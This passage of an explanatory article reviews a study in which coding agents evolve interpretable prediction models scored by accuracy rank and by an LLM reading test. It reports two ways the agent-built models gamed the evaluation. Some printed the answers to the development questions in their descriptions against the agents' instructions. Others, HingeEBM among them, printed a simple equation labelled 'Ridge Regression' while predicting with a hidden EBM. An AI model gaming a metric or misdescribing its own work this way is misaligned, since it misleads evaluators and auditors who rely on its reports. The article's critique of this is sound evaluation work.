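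The coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, starts with one file of model code. It edits the code, measures predictive performance and the reading score, and tries again, typically 50 to 200 times. It uses 43 of the questions during the search, and Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 for the final test.

They measured performance on 65 datasets with numerical outcomes, using at most 1,000 rows and 50 features from each. They ranked 16 standard models and 467 evolved ones by error on each dataset, averaged the ranks, and divided by the number of models, so a lower rank is better. TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model, had a rank of 0.16 but a reading score of only 0.17. Linear regression had the best reading score of the standard models, 0.69, but a rank of 0.60 or worse. One evolved model, HingeEBM, seemed to avoid the trade-off, with a rank of 0.19 and a reading score of 0.71.

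The models ranked similarly when other language models were the readers. Across 41 models, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-5.4's and at 0.85 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The scores themselves were less stable. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM fell to 0.50, and TabPFN and the ordinary EBM fell to about zero. One reason is that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text didn't contain the answer, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. Reading scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same reader.

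Singh and colleagues also tested whether the evolved models are useful. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by experts. Four AI agents answered the questions with standard tools and again with a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o graded the agents' analyses from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the experts'.

| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
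|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Pointing the agents to an existing package in the same words made little difference. For Codex and the two versions of Copilot, the change was never more than about 3%, so the gains don't come just from recommending a package. This test is closer to an application-grounded one, with AI agents as the intended users. But GPT-4o was also the reader in most of the searches, so the evolved models may suit GPT-4o in particular. The gain was much smaller for the strongest agent.

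### Recited answers and hidden models

Some evolved models scored better than they should have on the 43 development questions because they printed the answers in their own descriptions, against the agents' instructions. Their much lower scores on the 157 reserved questions revealed this. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets of questions correlated at 0.65. This is probably too high for the whole set of models, because leaving out models because their scores disagree automatically raises the correlation.

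The reserved questions do not detect when a model prints one equation and predicts with something else. For example, HingeEBM first fits a sum of bent lines. If this leaves enough variation unexplained, it trains an EBM on the errors and adds the EBM's output to its predictions. The printed text omits the EBM, replaces the bent lines with straight ones, and labels the result "Ridge Regression", a standard linear model that HingeEBM doesn't use.

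Singh and colleagues show what this does on data in which the effect of x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. HingeEBM printed

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

With x₀ and x₁ at zero and x₂ at 2, the equation gives 2.95, close to the true value of 3. With x₂ at −2, it gives −3.19, but the true value is −0.6. The hidden EBM captures the bend, so the model's own prediction should be much closer to −0.6, and someone who relied on the text to predict it would be badly wrong.

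The printed equation is therefore a surrogate, like the short tree that a hospital might fit to eCARTv5. HingeEBM gets its rank from the full model and its reading score from the surrogate. The reading questions also use synthetic data, which often follow a formula simple enough for the printed equation to describe the whole model. On the 65 datasets used for the rank, the hidden part of the model may contribute much more to the predictions. A fair comparison would either rank the printed equation by its own predictions or report its fidelity to the full model on those datasets.

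Several searches arrived at this design independently, which is unsurprising when one score rewards accurate predictions and the other rewards short text. It accounts for most of the best results among the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues highlight. These are eight of the ten:

| Evolved model | Rank | Reading score | Predicts with a model missing from its text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | Yes |
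| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 0.71 | Yes |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | Yes |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | Yes |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 0.76 | No |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | No |
| TinyDTDepth2 (a tree with four leaves) | 0.59 | 0.71 | No |
| SmartAdditive | 0.62 | 0.73 | No |

SparseSignedBasisPursuit, which has no hidden part, still beats linear regression on both measures. But its rank of 0.48 is far behind TabPFN's 0.16, so most of the apparent improvement on the trade-off depends on text that leaves out part of the model.

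A simplified equation can still help someone who wants to learn about the data rather than the model. On a BLADE question about mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed coefficients showed the agents a small effect of gender, and the grade for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. The same coefficients could mislead an auditor who has to know why the model refused a particular loan.

Singh and colleagues designed their score for AI agents and say it is unclear how well it measures interpretability for people. The ordinary EBM got a reading score of only 0.49 with GPT-4o, partly because its printed tables are long. People usually see an EBM as a set of plots, so their results may well differ. There are no human results to compare this score with, unlike the image-matching score. Giving people the same 157 questions, with plots as well as text, would show whether they find the same models easy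 to read.
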